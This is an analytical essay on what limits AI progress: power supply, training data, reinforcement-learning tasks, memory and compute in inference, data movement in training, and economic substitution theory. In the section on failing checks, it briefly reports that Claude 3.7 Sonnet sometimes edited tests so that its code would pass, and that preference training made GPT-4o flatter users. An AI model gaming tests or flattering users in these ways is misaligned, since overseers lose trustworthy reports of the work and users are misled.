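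Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters*, expect the buildout to continue despite the limits of the grid. They expect generators on the data centres' own sites, known as behind-the-meter power, to supply well over half of new US capacity from 2028. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of this market, so it has some interest in the conclusion, but they count 75 GW of binding orders. The IEA expects far less, with 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas power running by 2030, mostly in the US. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building, and a site that generates its own power reliably needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses.

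Announced data center projects are a poor guide to future power demand. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Institute, 2026) predicts that operators will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only a quarter of the planned power would come into use. The official outlook for the grid has improved slightly. The reliability regulator NERC found no high-risk regions for summer 2026, and *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) quotes analysts who called this a reprieve. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that NERC expects winter demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions but finds that supply has improved.

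So far, limited power has delayed particular sites, but total capacity has kept doubling, and forecasts of a real shortage are for 2027 and later. Such a shortage would slow every use of AI to some degree. The longest delays would be in making uses that need a lot of energy per task, such as video and agents, affordable.

### Public text, and the forecast that it would run out

Training data has no common unit like the watt, and developers publish little about the data they hold. The figures below are the most informative public ones, though several are a few years old.

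| Kind of data | Known amount | Known growth |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | About 300 trillion usable tokens (2024 estimate) | About 7% a year |
| Public images | 8–23 trillion (2022 estimate) | About 8% a year |
| Public video | Over 260 million hours uploaded to YouTube each year | Not published |
| Recorded human work | Not published | Not published |
| Practice tasks with automatic checking | Not published; under 4,000 problems in one known training stage | Not published |
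| Model-written data | No fixed stock | Grows with inference compute |
| Robot recordings | 270,000 hours at one company (late 2025) | 10,000 hours a week at that company |

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) compared the slow growth of available text and images with the much faster growth of training datasets to estimate when developers would run out of new data. It projected that they would exhaust high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026. A 2024 revision moved the date for public text as a whole to between 2026 and 2032. By 2024, researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as hand-picked sources, and that training on the same text several times could further improve a model.

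Published dataset sizes still fit that window. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025, which works out to 2.6-fold growth per year. At that rate, a dataset would reach 300 trillion tokens in 2027. This estimate is rough, because Qwen3's data included a large amount of model-written text and most leading American developers no longer publish their totals.

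The forecast about the stock of public text may therefore turn out right, but the stall that some people expected to follow hasn't appeared. Developers put more effort into practice tasks and model-written data instead. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Public text grows more slowly than any of the hardware inputs, but that hasn't made it the bottleneck, because it started out abundant and had substitutes.

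### Practice tasks and recorded human work

A reinforcement learning environment supplies problems, a place to act, and a check that scores the result. A coding environment, for instance, runs the model's program and tests whether it works. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that one stage of Qwen3's training used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs. The pairs had to be new to the model, cover many subjects, and be as hard as the model could handle.

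Training problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for the model because of how the training works. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a few to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a pass-or-fail check, scores vary most when the model succeeds half the time. A set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and developers have to keep finding harder ones.

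According to Patel and AJ, AI companies hire scientists with doctorates through firms such as Scale AI and Mercor to write training questions, answers and rubrics (criteria that a second model uses to grade an answer). For HealthBench, a set of medical test conversations, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the rubrics. Companies also learn from what people do inside their products, which Patel and AJ consider the most valuable dataset. The supply of this data depends on paid experts and active users, so it probably grows more slowly than compute, though no public count exists to confirm this.

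### How data differs from the other inputs

Developers can reuse training text and copy it for free, unlike chip time, which can be used only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text, but the benefit of further repetition faded.

Training data is also more specific to particular abilities than hardware is. The same Nvidia chip can train a chatbot or a video model. Mathematics problems help with some related skills, and Patel and AJ mention that OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to. But there is no general rate at which one kind of data can substitute for another.

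Compute can also be used to generate training data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. At that rate, they would produce 300 trillion tokens, as much as the whole usable stock of public text, in about four hours. Most of this text would be of little use for training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' unfiltered output lose the rarer parts of the original data.

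Developers can generate new training examples when a program can check a model's answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, the developer can run a hundred attempts and keep the correct solution, which may not have existed before. Patel and AJ conclude that reinforcement learning uses data efficiently but compute inefficiently. In subjects with reliable checks, the shortage shifts from data to compute and the memory bandwidth that decoding needs.

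Checks can also fail. Patel and AJ report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass. When no program can judge the answer, developers use a model with a rubric, which lets them train on more subjects but gives a less reliable signal. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' preferences, which helped make it flatter them.

### Abilities short of data

Coding and mathematics have plenty of training data because programs can check the answers. Writing and strategy have many human examples but no clear right answers, so extra compute improves AI performance on them less.

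Training data for long tasks is scarce even when someone can check the result. One copy of an environment can host 1,440 one-minute attempts a day, but only eight that last three hours. Running more copies in parallel helps but requires more servers. Patel and AJ note that tasks on live websites also run into captchas and blocks on automated visitors. Training agents to work for days therefore takes far more compute and engineering per example than training a model to answer exam questions.

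Video is plentiful, but it is more useful for training video generators, which produce video, than robots, which produce movements. A film of someone folding a shirt doesn't record the forces involved or the commands a robot would send to each joint. Robot developers mostly have to collect that information themselves, often by having people steer the robots. The Open X-Embodiment project of 2023 pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of recordings and adding 10,000 more each week. People upload 270,000 hours of video to YouTube in about nine hours.

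At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist AI's collection would nearly triple in the first year but grow by only two-thirds in the second, because a fixed weekly addition is a shrinking share of the total. To keep pace with compute, the company would have to add people and robots every year. Simulation can use compute to produce robot data, provided that the simulated physics is right. Patel and AJ describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead learned to exploit a software glitch that let it slide along without taking a step.

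## Calculations of which tasks need which input

Engineers can estimate on paper how much of each input a task uses, from a model's published dimensions and a chip's specifications.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it moves between memory and the arithmetic units. The corresponding ratio for a chip is its compute divided by its memory bandwidth. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or 295 operations per byte. Tasks with an intensity below 295 are memory-bound on an H100, and tasks above it are compute-bound. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, call this threshold the H100's ridge point.

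Decode for a single user falls far below the ridge. The chip fetches each 16-bit (two-byte) weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. A batch of 100 users raises this to nearly 100 operations per byte, and prefill can go far higher even with one user.

The gain levels off because the chip also has to move the tokens' own data. If *L* tokens pass through a weight matrix with *m* rows and *d* columns, and each number takes *b* bytes, the intensity is

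2*mdL* / [*b*(*md* + *dL* + *mL*)].

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved to or from memory is about 1 for one token, 355 for 429 tokens and 1,830 for 17,000 tokens. It stays below 2,048 for any number of tokens.

Epoch AI converts operations and bytes into time by assuming that a step takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is longer. It doesn't add the two times because chips can do both at once, for example by loading the next layer's weights while computing the current layer.

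The remaining formulas depend on attention, the part of a model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. For each new token, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with the key of each earlier token, then averages those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The KV cache stores the keys and values. Each layer has many heads, which run this process in parallel.

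| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Operations on weights, per token | 2 × active parameters |
| Operations in attention, per token | 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers |
| Bytes of weights read, per pass | Total parameters × bytes per parameter |
| Bytes of KV cache, per user | Numbers stored per token and layer × layers × bytes per number × context length |

According to *HBF Sucks?* (2026), an ordinary model caches 2 × (key-value heads) × (head size) numbers per token in each layer. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. At two bytes per number, *SAGA* (2026) puts the model's cache for a 32,000-token session at about 10.7 gigabytes.

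The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the attention computation needed to read the text grows with the square of its length, because a longer text has more tokens and each token attends to more earlier ones.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* page lists 61 layers and 64 attention heads. In Epoch AI's example, a rack of 72 GB200 chips performs 720 PFLOP/s on 4-bit weights and half that on 8-bit attention, with a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second.

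For a user who sends 8,000 tokens and wants 1,000 back, prefill needs 64 billion operations per token on the 32 billion active parameters, which takes 0.71 milliseconds for the whole input. Each token attends only to the text before it, so the average context is 4,000 tokens, and attention adds 0.18 milliseconds. The total of 0.89 milliseconds is close to Epoch AI's rounded figure of 1 millisecond per user.

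During decode, the rack reads 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, which takes about 870 milliseconds however many users share the batch. It also reads each user's cache 1,000 times. The cache averages 8,500 tokens at 35 kilobytes each, or 300 megabytes, so these 1,000 reads add 0.52 milliseconds per user.

Epoch AI says the arithmetic in decode takes 0.3 milliseconds per user and, later in the same article, 0.5. The lower value fits a calculation from the model's dimensions, in which operations on weights take 0.09 milliseconds and attention takes 0.19, for a total of 0.28. This total covers the whole 1,000-token answer, although the article describes it as the time for one decoding step. The 0.5 may be a mistake, since it matches the time for reading the cache. At 0.28 milliseconds per user, a batch of 200 users needs about 56 milliseconds of decode arithmetic, rather than the 100 that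 the higher value implies.

The next table repeats the calculation for longer inputs. All times are in milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer.

| | 8,000 tokens in | 25,000 tokens in | 128,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, operations on weights, per user | 0.71 | 2.2 | 11.4 |
| Prefill, attention, per user | 0.18 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| Decode, all arithmetic, per user | 0.28 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| **All arithmetic, per user** | **1.2** | **4.6** | **60** |
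| Reading the cache, per user | 0.52 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| Reading the weights, shared by the batch | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Users at which compute becomes the bottleneck | 1,300 | 280 | 17 |

The last row assumes that idle compute during decode goes to the next users' prefill. Each extra user adds more arithmetic than memory traffic, so compute eventually becomes the bottleneck, at 17 users for 128,000-token inputs.

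Epoch AI's own crossover points are 869 users at 8,000 tokens and 130 users at 25,000 tokens. The first is lower than 1,300 because of rounding and the higher value for decode arithmetic. The second probably reflects a more detailed version of the model, in which attention overlaps less with other work. In both sets of figures, the crossover falls steeply as inputs get longer.

Real racks stay short of bandwidth up to a higher number of users than these ideal times suggest. At the efficiencies Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, 65% for compute and 30% for bandwidth, the crossover rises to about 45 users at 128,000 tokens and 1,500 at 25,000, and is practically out of reach at 8,000. Speculative decoding moves the bottleneck back towards compute. A small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, so each reading of the weights produces more text. Epoch AI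 estimates that this triples decode throughput and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Epoch AI then scaled up its model to cover the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, with a minimum speed of 35 tokens a second for each user. The right-hand column below uses only the arithmetic times, at 65% efficiency, and leaves out memory.

| Input tokens per request | World supply, output tokens per second (Epoch AI) | Supply if compute were the only limit |
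|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 30 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 7 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 540 million |

With an input of 8,000 tokens, memory traffic and the speed requirement reduce output by about a third from what compute alone would allow. At 128,000 tokens, compute is almost the only limit. Making the input 16 times longer cuts supply by a factor of 40, mainly because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the input length.

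### Reading a long text afresh or reusing the cache

Epoch AI nevertheless describes long-context requests, such as those in software engineering, as "more deeply memory-bound". This is compatible with a crossover that falls as inputs get longer, because the two statements apply to different situations. The calculation treats every request as a single turn, so the rack processes the whole input from scratch. A coding agent instead works in many rounds, each adding a little to a text the model has already processed.

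*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from recorded runs of coding agents. Tasks took an average of 157 rounds, and the average context was 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round. A system that keeps the KV cache can therefore skip prefill for 98.7% of the context.

For Kimi with a 128,000-token context, processing the whole context from scratch takes 60 milliseconds of arithmetic and 8 milliseconds of cache reading per user. If all but 429 tokens are already in the cache, the arithmetic falls to less than 4 milliseconds and the cache reading stays at 8. Adding users increases both in the same proportion, so no batch size makes the cached case compute-bound. Long inputs are therefore compute-bound when the model first reads them and memory-bound when an agent returns to them.

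Lau and colleagues classify coding agents as compute-bound, calculating an intensity of 2,409 operations per byte, above the H100's ridge point of 295. Their figure for chat is 181, below the ridge point. But they use the full input length, as if the chip processed the whole context in every round. For 429 new tokens, the formula for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gives 355, slightly above the ridge point, and it leaves out the time needed to fetch the cache.

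The two analyses agree about memory capacity. Lau and colleagues calculate that 40 coding agents running a small model (8 billion parameters) need more than the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, while 80 chat sessions need 26 gigabytes.

An agent's cache takes up memory even while the agent waits for a program to run or a web page to load. According to *SAGA*, current systems often delete caches during these waits and have to regenerate them afterwards. Regenerating a 128,000-token cache for Kimi takes 57 milliseconds of the whole rack's compute.

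Operators can instead move caches to solid-state drives, but the link to storage may then become the bottleneck. Wu and colleagues calculate that an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 loads about 22 gigabytes of cache for every thousand trillion operations. A server with eight Hopper chips running at full speed would need to load about 350 gigabytes a second, but its storage link carries at most 50. The usual growth statistics for AI hardware don't cover this link.

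### Many agents at once

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context. This reduces the arithmetic required but not the memory. In an example from *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026), five agents with 4,000 tokens each do, in total, a fifth of the attention work of one agent with 20,000 tokens. But the five caches together hold as many tokens as the single one, and each may store its own copy of any instructions the agents share.

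A Kimi cache of 32,700 tokens takes 1.15 gigabytes, so the GB200 rack could hold about 11,000 of them beside the weights. With caches as large as Llama-3-70B's, it could hold about 1,200. The rack couldn't generate tokens for all 11,000 agents at once, because reading its full memory takes 78 milliseconds at 30% of its rated bandwidth, and a speed of 35 tokens a second per agent allows 29 milliseconds per token. Without speculative decoding, roughly a third of the agents could be writing at any moment. Bandwidth is therefore the bottleneck when most agents are writing, and memory capacity when most are waiting for tools.

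Longer contexts make both problems worse. *Lachesis* (2026) reports that the peak context in an agent workload was 29 times that of a conventional chatbot. One proposed remedy is high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that it would provide ten times the capacity. But flash wears out with repeated writing, so they consider it unsuitable for a cache that changes with every token. It could hold the model's weights and slow-changing material such as a code library, which would leave more HBM for caches.

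### How compressed attention trades compute for memory

These cache sizes depend heavily on Kimi's use of multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model. For each token and layer, the cache holds one short list of numbers, called a latent, instead of a separate key and value for every head. As *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, learned matrices can rebuild all the keys and values from the latent. Kimi stores about 576 numbers per token and layer, 512 for the latent and the rest for the token's position. With separate keys and values, it would store 16,384.

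Rebuilding every key for every new token would waste a lot of compute, but the chip can avoid this by rearranging the calculation. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying its query *q* by that token's key *k*. The key is *Wc*, where *c* is the latent and *W* is the matrix that expands it, and *q* · (*Wc*) equals (*W*ᵀ*q*) · *c*. The chip can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored latents. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

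With MLA, each comparison involves 512 numbers instead of 128. Attention arithmetic in decode roughly quadruples, or triples once the position numbers are included, according to Epoch AI. For an 8,000-token request on the GB200 rack, MLA adds about 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic per user but cuts cache-reading time from 15 milliseconds to 0.5.

That comparison overstates MLA's advantage, because few large models still store separate keys and values for every head. Llama-3-70B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value. If Kimi did the same with 8 shared sets, reading its cache would take 1.8 milliseconds, still more than three times as long as with MLA.

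Attention with separate 8-bit keys and values performs 2 operations per byte of cache, and MLA performs about 230. The rack's ridge point for 8-bit work is 625 operations per byte, so attention in decode is memory-bound even with MLA, though by a far smaller margin.

MLA also lets designers adjust compute and memory separately, because adding heads increases the arithmetic in attention but doesn't have to enlarge the latent. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model that uses MLA with 64 heads, a number its developers chose partly to reduce attention overhead.

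Sparse attention saves bandwidth and compute by reading only part of the cache for each token, but *Lachesis* notes that the system still has to store the whole cache. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, loads 13 to 36 gigabytes of stored cache per thousand trillion operations, compared with about 5 for DeepSeek-V3. The newer model does less arithmetic, so the link to storage is a tighter limit relative to compute.

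Most of Kimi K3's layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, so their computation per token doesn't rise with the length of the text. Moonshot AI advertises a million-token context window for the model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for this design at full length consists of benchmark scores, not measurements of how the attention behaves. If fixed-size summaries preserve enough detail, forecasts of long context based on memory growth will be too pessimistic.

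### How far one training run can spread

In training, data movement limits how many chips can usefully work together. A developer updates the weights after each batch of text, and each update can start only after the previous one finishes. To finish a larger run in the same time, the developer has to divide each update among more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece. Multiplying two *d* × *d* matrices takes about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers. Smaller pieces therefore involve fewer operations per number moved, and eventually the chips spend their time waiting for data.

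*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) simulated training runs lasting three months. It estimated that clusters of H100s would start to lose efficiency to data movement at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the compute of the largest runs at the time. The estimate for the older A100 was higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because compute increased more from the A100 to the H100 than memory and interconnect bandwidth did.

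A second limit comes from delay, which buying more chips doesn't reduce. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives this limit as follows. A model with *N* parameters needs about 20*N* tokens of training text, so with batches of *B* tokens the developer makes 20*N*/*B* updates. Each update involves four matrix multiplications per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each multiplication takes at least time *t*. Training a model with *n* layers therefore takes at least 80*Nnt*/*B*. For a three-month run with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

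Better hardware raises the size of training run at which efficiency falls, and raises it much more when several things improve together. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of H100 clusters, cutting all delays tenfold moved this threshold to 10²⁹ FLOP, and connecting all the chips at the speed used within a single server moved it to 4 × 10²⁹. Both changes together moved it to 5 × 10³¹.

Larger batches make more difference, because the maximum compute grows with the square of *B*/*n*. Beyond a critical batch size, though, adding more text to each update brings little benefit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows slowly as models get larger. Days before they published, Zhang and colleagues reported that it grows faster, in proportion to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. Epoch AI calculated that this would raise the efficiency limit from 2 × 10²⁸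 to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. An even steeper rule from DeepSeek would raise it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered "rather optimistic".

Later work mostly supports larger batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during training, though more and more slowly, and doesn't seem to depend on model size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon, a newer method of updating weights, needs less text than the standard method, and that its advantage doesn't shrink as batches grow. The theory is still unsettled. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original account of critical batch size no longer describes current practice.

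However, developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this requires more updates in sequence and leaves less work to divide within each one, so these runs would reach the limits sooner.

No run has come close to either limit yet. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, those runs would total 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. That would be about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, just below the original estimate of the limit and about 200 times below the revised one. Data movement between chips therefore can't explain the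 order in which abilities have arrived so far. If it becomes a constraint, it will slow the arrival of all abilities that depend on very large training runs.

### Images, video and robots

A model that takes images or sound as input first converts them into something like tokens. This step takes little compute in Kimi, whose image encoder has 400 million parameters, about an eightieth of the number active for each token. The rest of the input processing is prefill, which is compute-bound. Ma and Patterson list multimodal models as short of memory, but their category includes models that generate images, sound and video. Memory could still become the bottleneck for input if a user asks many questions about the same long recording, because the model would reuse a large cache, as an agent does.

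Training on images also needs ordinary processors to unpack and resize each picture before the AI chips can use it, an input that hardware statistics leave out. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured 11 models and found that this preparation was the bottleneck for images and medical scans, while compute was the bottleneck for text. Fetching files from storage took at most 7% of the time per batch. *MLSYSIM* (2026) estimates that text training reads less than a megabyte a second from storage, while training a standard image recogniser on eight A100s reads about 2 gigabytes a second. Companies can relieve the preparation bottleneck relatively easily by adding ordinary processors or preparing the images in advance.

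Most video generators use diffusion, the method that needs only more compute according to Ma and Patterson's table. A diffusion model processes all parts of a clip together, so it uses each weight it fetches on many thousands of tokens, even for a single user. It repeats this pass many times to refine the result. If every frame attends to every other, doubling the clip's length quadruples the compute needed for attention.

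Robot control is the hardest case to calculate, because little published work applies these methods to it. The closest is Ma and Patterson's discussion of mobile devices, which have tight energy budgets, can't use HBM and serve one user at a time. A model running on the robot itself would face similar conditions. With only one user, the chip reads all the weights for each pass and uses them once. A low-power memory module like those Ma and Patterson list delivers 51 gigabytes a second. At that rate, reading a model with 3 billion 4-bit parameters would take 29 milliseconds, which allows about 34 passes a second. A larger model would respond more slowly, however much compute the robot carried. But a robot maker first has to train a competent model, and the shortage of recordings is likely to be a limit before memory is.

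### Predicted bottlenecks

The predictions for video and newly read text are the most reliable, because they follow directly from how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. The predictions for agents are less reliable because they depend on cache designs, which vary between models. Compute per chip has grown faster than memory capacity and somewhat faster than bandwidth. If inputs set the order, video generation and image input should therefore become practical at scale before long-running and parallel agents. Robot control should come last, because its training data grows only as people collect it by hand. This order could still change if the abilities differed greatly in how much of each input they needed at the start.

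| Ability | Bottleneck in training | Bottleneck in running it at scale | What could change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Compute | Compute for new text, memory bandwidth for reused text | Layers with a fixed-size summary |
| Long-running agents | Memory bandwidth and hard practice tasks | Memory bandwidth, including links to storage | Smaller caches, faster storage links |
| Many parallel agents | Memory bandwidth and hard practice tasks | Memory capacity | High-bandwidth flash, less waiting for tools |
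| Image and audio input | Ordinary processors that prepare the data, then compute | Compute | Long recordings that users return to |
| Video generation | Compute | Compute | Fewer refinement passes, or generation one token at a time |
| Robot control | Recordings of robots at work | Memory bandwidth on the robot | Accurate simulation, or running the model in a data centre |

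## Economic theory on whether the slowest input sets the pace

Agents and robots might arrive late because some of their inputs grow slowly, but only if developers can't compensate for a slow input by using more of a fast one. Economists have studied this kind of substitution since the 1930s, mostly between workers and machines, and their formulas work just as well for compute and memory.

### Three production functions

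A production function is a formula for how much output a set of inputs can produce. Suppose an AI service has two inputs, *F* and *S*, which both start at 1. *F* grows fast and *S* grows slowly.

If the service needs its inputs in fixed proportions, output is the smaller of *F* and *S*, and any surplus of the larger input goes unused. Economists call this a Leontief function. Stanford's calculator applies a version of it to growth rates.

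In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, output is √(*F* × *S*). Doubling either input raises output by 41%, however scarce the other is. With perfect substitutes, output is the average, (*F* + *S*)/2, and enough of one input can replace the other entirely.

Suppose *F* grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, like the world's AI compute, and *S* by a factor of 1.2, like the memory on a chip. (The pair is only an illustration, since the first rate is for a whole industry and the second is for a single chip.) After three years, *F* is 39.3 and *S* is 1.73. Output has grown 1.7-fold with fixed proportions, 8.2-fold with Cobb-Douglas and 20.5-fold with perfect substitutes.

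The constant-elasticity function contains all three as special cases:

*Y* = (½*F*ʳ + ½*S*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *Y* is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If one input's price rises by 1% relative to the other's, a company that minimises its costs cuts its use of that input relative to the other by σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Two of the values in the table, 0.76 and 2.58, are estimates from AI research.

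| Production function | Elasticity (σ) | Growth in output over three years | Effect of 1% more of the slow input in year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1.7× | 1% |
| Constant elasticity | 0.5 | 3.3× | 0.96% |
| Constant elasticity | 0.76 | 5.7× | 0.73% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 8.2× | 0.5% |
| Constant elasticity | 2.58 | 15.9× | 0.13% |
| Perfect substitutes | Infinite | 20.5× | 0.04% |

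At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the slow input gradually becomes the bottleneck. Output grows 77% in the first year, 44% in the second, 29% in the third and 23% in the fourth, approaching the slow input's growth rate of 20%. With Cobb-Douglas, output doubles every year and neither input ever becomes the bottleneck.

When inputs are complements, growth in the plentiful input alone can raise output only so far. If *S* stays fixed and *F* grows without end, output can rise at most by a factor of 2 to the power σ/(1 − σ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for AI research with a fixed amount of compute and an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Research could go at most twice as fast with an elasticity of 0.5, and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83. If the plentiful input grew by a factor of 3.4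 a year, output would reach 90% of the lower ceiling in under two years, but would take nearly sixteen years to reach 90% of the higher one. Mild complementarity therefore makes little difference to a forecast of only a few years.

### Induced innovation

An elasticity describes a given technology, so it can change as engineers change the technology. When an input becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives companies a reason to invent ways of using less of it. The economist John Hicks proposed this idea, called induced innovation, in 1932. *Economic Conditions for Innovation* (2020) describes how researchers tested it first on wages and labour-saving inventions, then on farming and energy, but calls the wider literature on what causes innovation inconclusive.

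Oil is one of the better cases. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) fitted a model to US data and found a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and the other inputs, capital and labour. Energy-saving innovation then took off with the oil shocks of the 1970s, and they infer from this that the other inputs can replace a good deal of energy in the long run. Their model of the world economy, in *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), produces the same pattern, with each input's share of total costs staying fairly stable, as a Cobb-Douglas function predicts.

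The economist Charles Jones suggested why elasticities might rise over time. Suppose every known recipe for a product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but the proportions differ between recipes. A recipe yields *a* units of output per unit of compute and *b* per unit of memory. If inventors find recipes at random, and *a* and *b* follow independent Pareto distributions with the same exponent, which makes very productive recipes rare, the best recipes lie roughly along a curve *a* × *b* = *c*, where *c* rises as inventors find more recipes. A company with *F* units of compute and *S* units of memory picks the recipe that leaves neither input idle, so its output *Y* equals both *aF* and *bS*. Substituting *a* = *Y*/*F* and *b* = *Y*/*S* into the equation for the curve gives *Y* = √(*cFS*), which is a Cobb-Douglas function even though no single recipe allows any substitution between inputs.

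Growiec (2006) found that this result depends on the two productivities being independent. If they are linked, the limits of the individual recipes can persist in the long run.

For AI, the recipes are model designs and the software that runs them. Kimi K2.6's compressed attention does more arithmetic so that it can use a cache about 3.6 times smaller than a grouped-query design would need. Memory growing 1.2 times a year would take seven years to increase by that factor. DeepSeek introduced the technique while US export controls restricted its chip supply, and may have been responding to this kind of scarcity.

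The claim that the slowest input sets the pace is therefore most reliable over periods too short for redesign. For a finished model on a given rack, hardware inputs are strong complements. If the chips do arithmetic and move data at the same time, the slower process sets the speed, which is the fixed-proportions case. If they do one after the other, the two times add up, which is the constant-elasticity formula with σ = 0.5. Over several years, developers can change the model, and chip designers can change the balance between arithmetic and data movement.

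### What redesign can't remove

Some efficiency gains have a clear limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel, the program that carries out an operation on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, better ones can at most double that. Perfect software could get about 1.5 times as much compute and 3.3 times as much bandwidth out of the same rack, given the efficiencies Epoch AI fitted to measured runs. Moving from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers would give at most another factor of four.

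The parts of a system that engineers haven't improved also limit the total savings from improving the others. Cunningham and colleagues consider an algorithm with two necessary steps. If each step uses half the compute and AI helps with only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for this reason. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* likewise predicts that the returns to research will drop near the theoretical limit of the hardware, but they could stay high for a while if today's systems are far from that limit.

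Other constraints have little to do with efficiency. A model can't use a detail from a long document unless it has stored the detail or rereads the document. Signals take time to travel between chips. A robot needs an hour to make an hour of recordings.

### Estimates of substitution in AI

The estimate most closely tied to hardware measures how well training text can substitute for model size. The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, *n*, and its number of training tokens, *d*. The part of the error that more parameters or tokens can remove is *A*/*n*ᵅ + *B*/*d*ᵝ, where *A* and *B* are constants. If the two exponents are equal and quality is the inverse of this part of the error, quality is a constant-elasticity function of *n* and *d*, with σ = 1/(1 + α). Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate an elasticity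 of about 0.76, which makes parameters and text mild complements. The exponents they quote from several studies range from 0.18 to 0.37, which would put the elasticity between 0.73 and 0.85. Parameters take up memory, so a developer short of memory can train a smaller model on more text, but each further cut in size requires a larger increase in text.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the compute used for experiments, which measures how well one can replace the other. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. The estimate uses headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company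 in one year.

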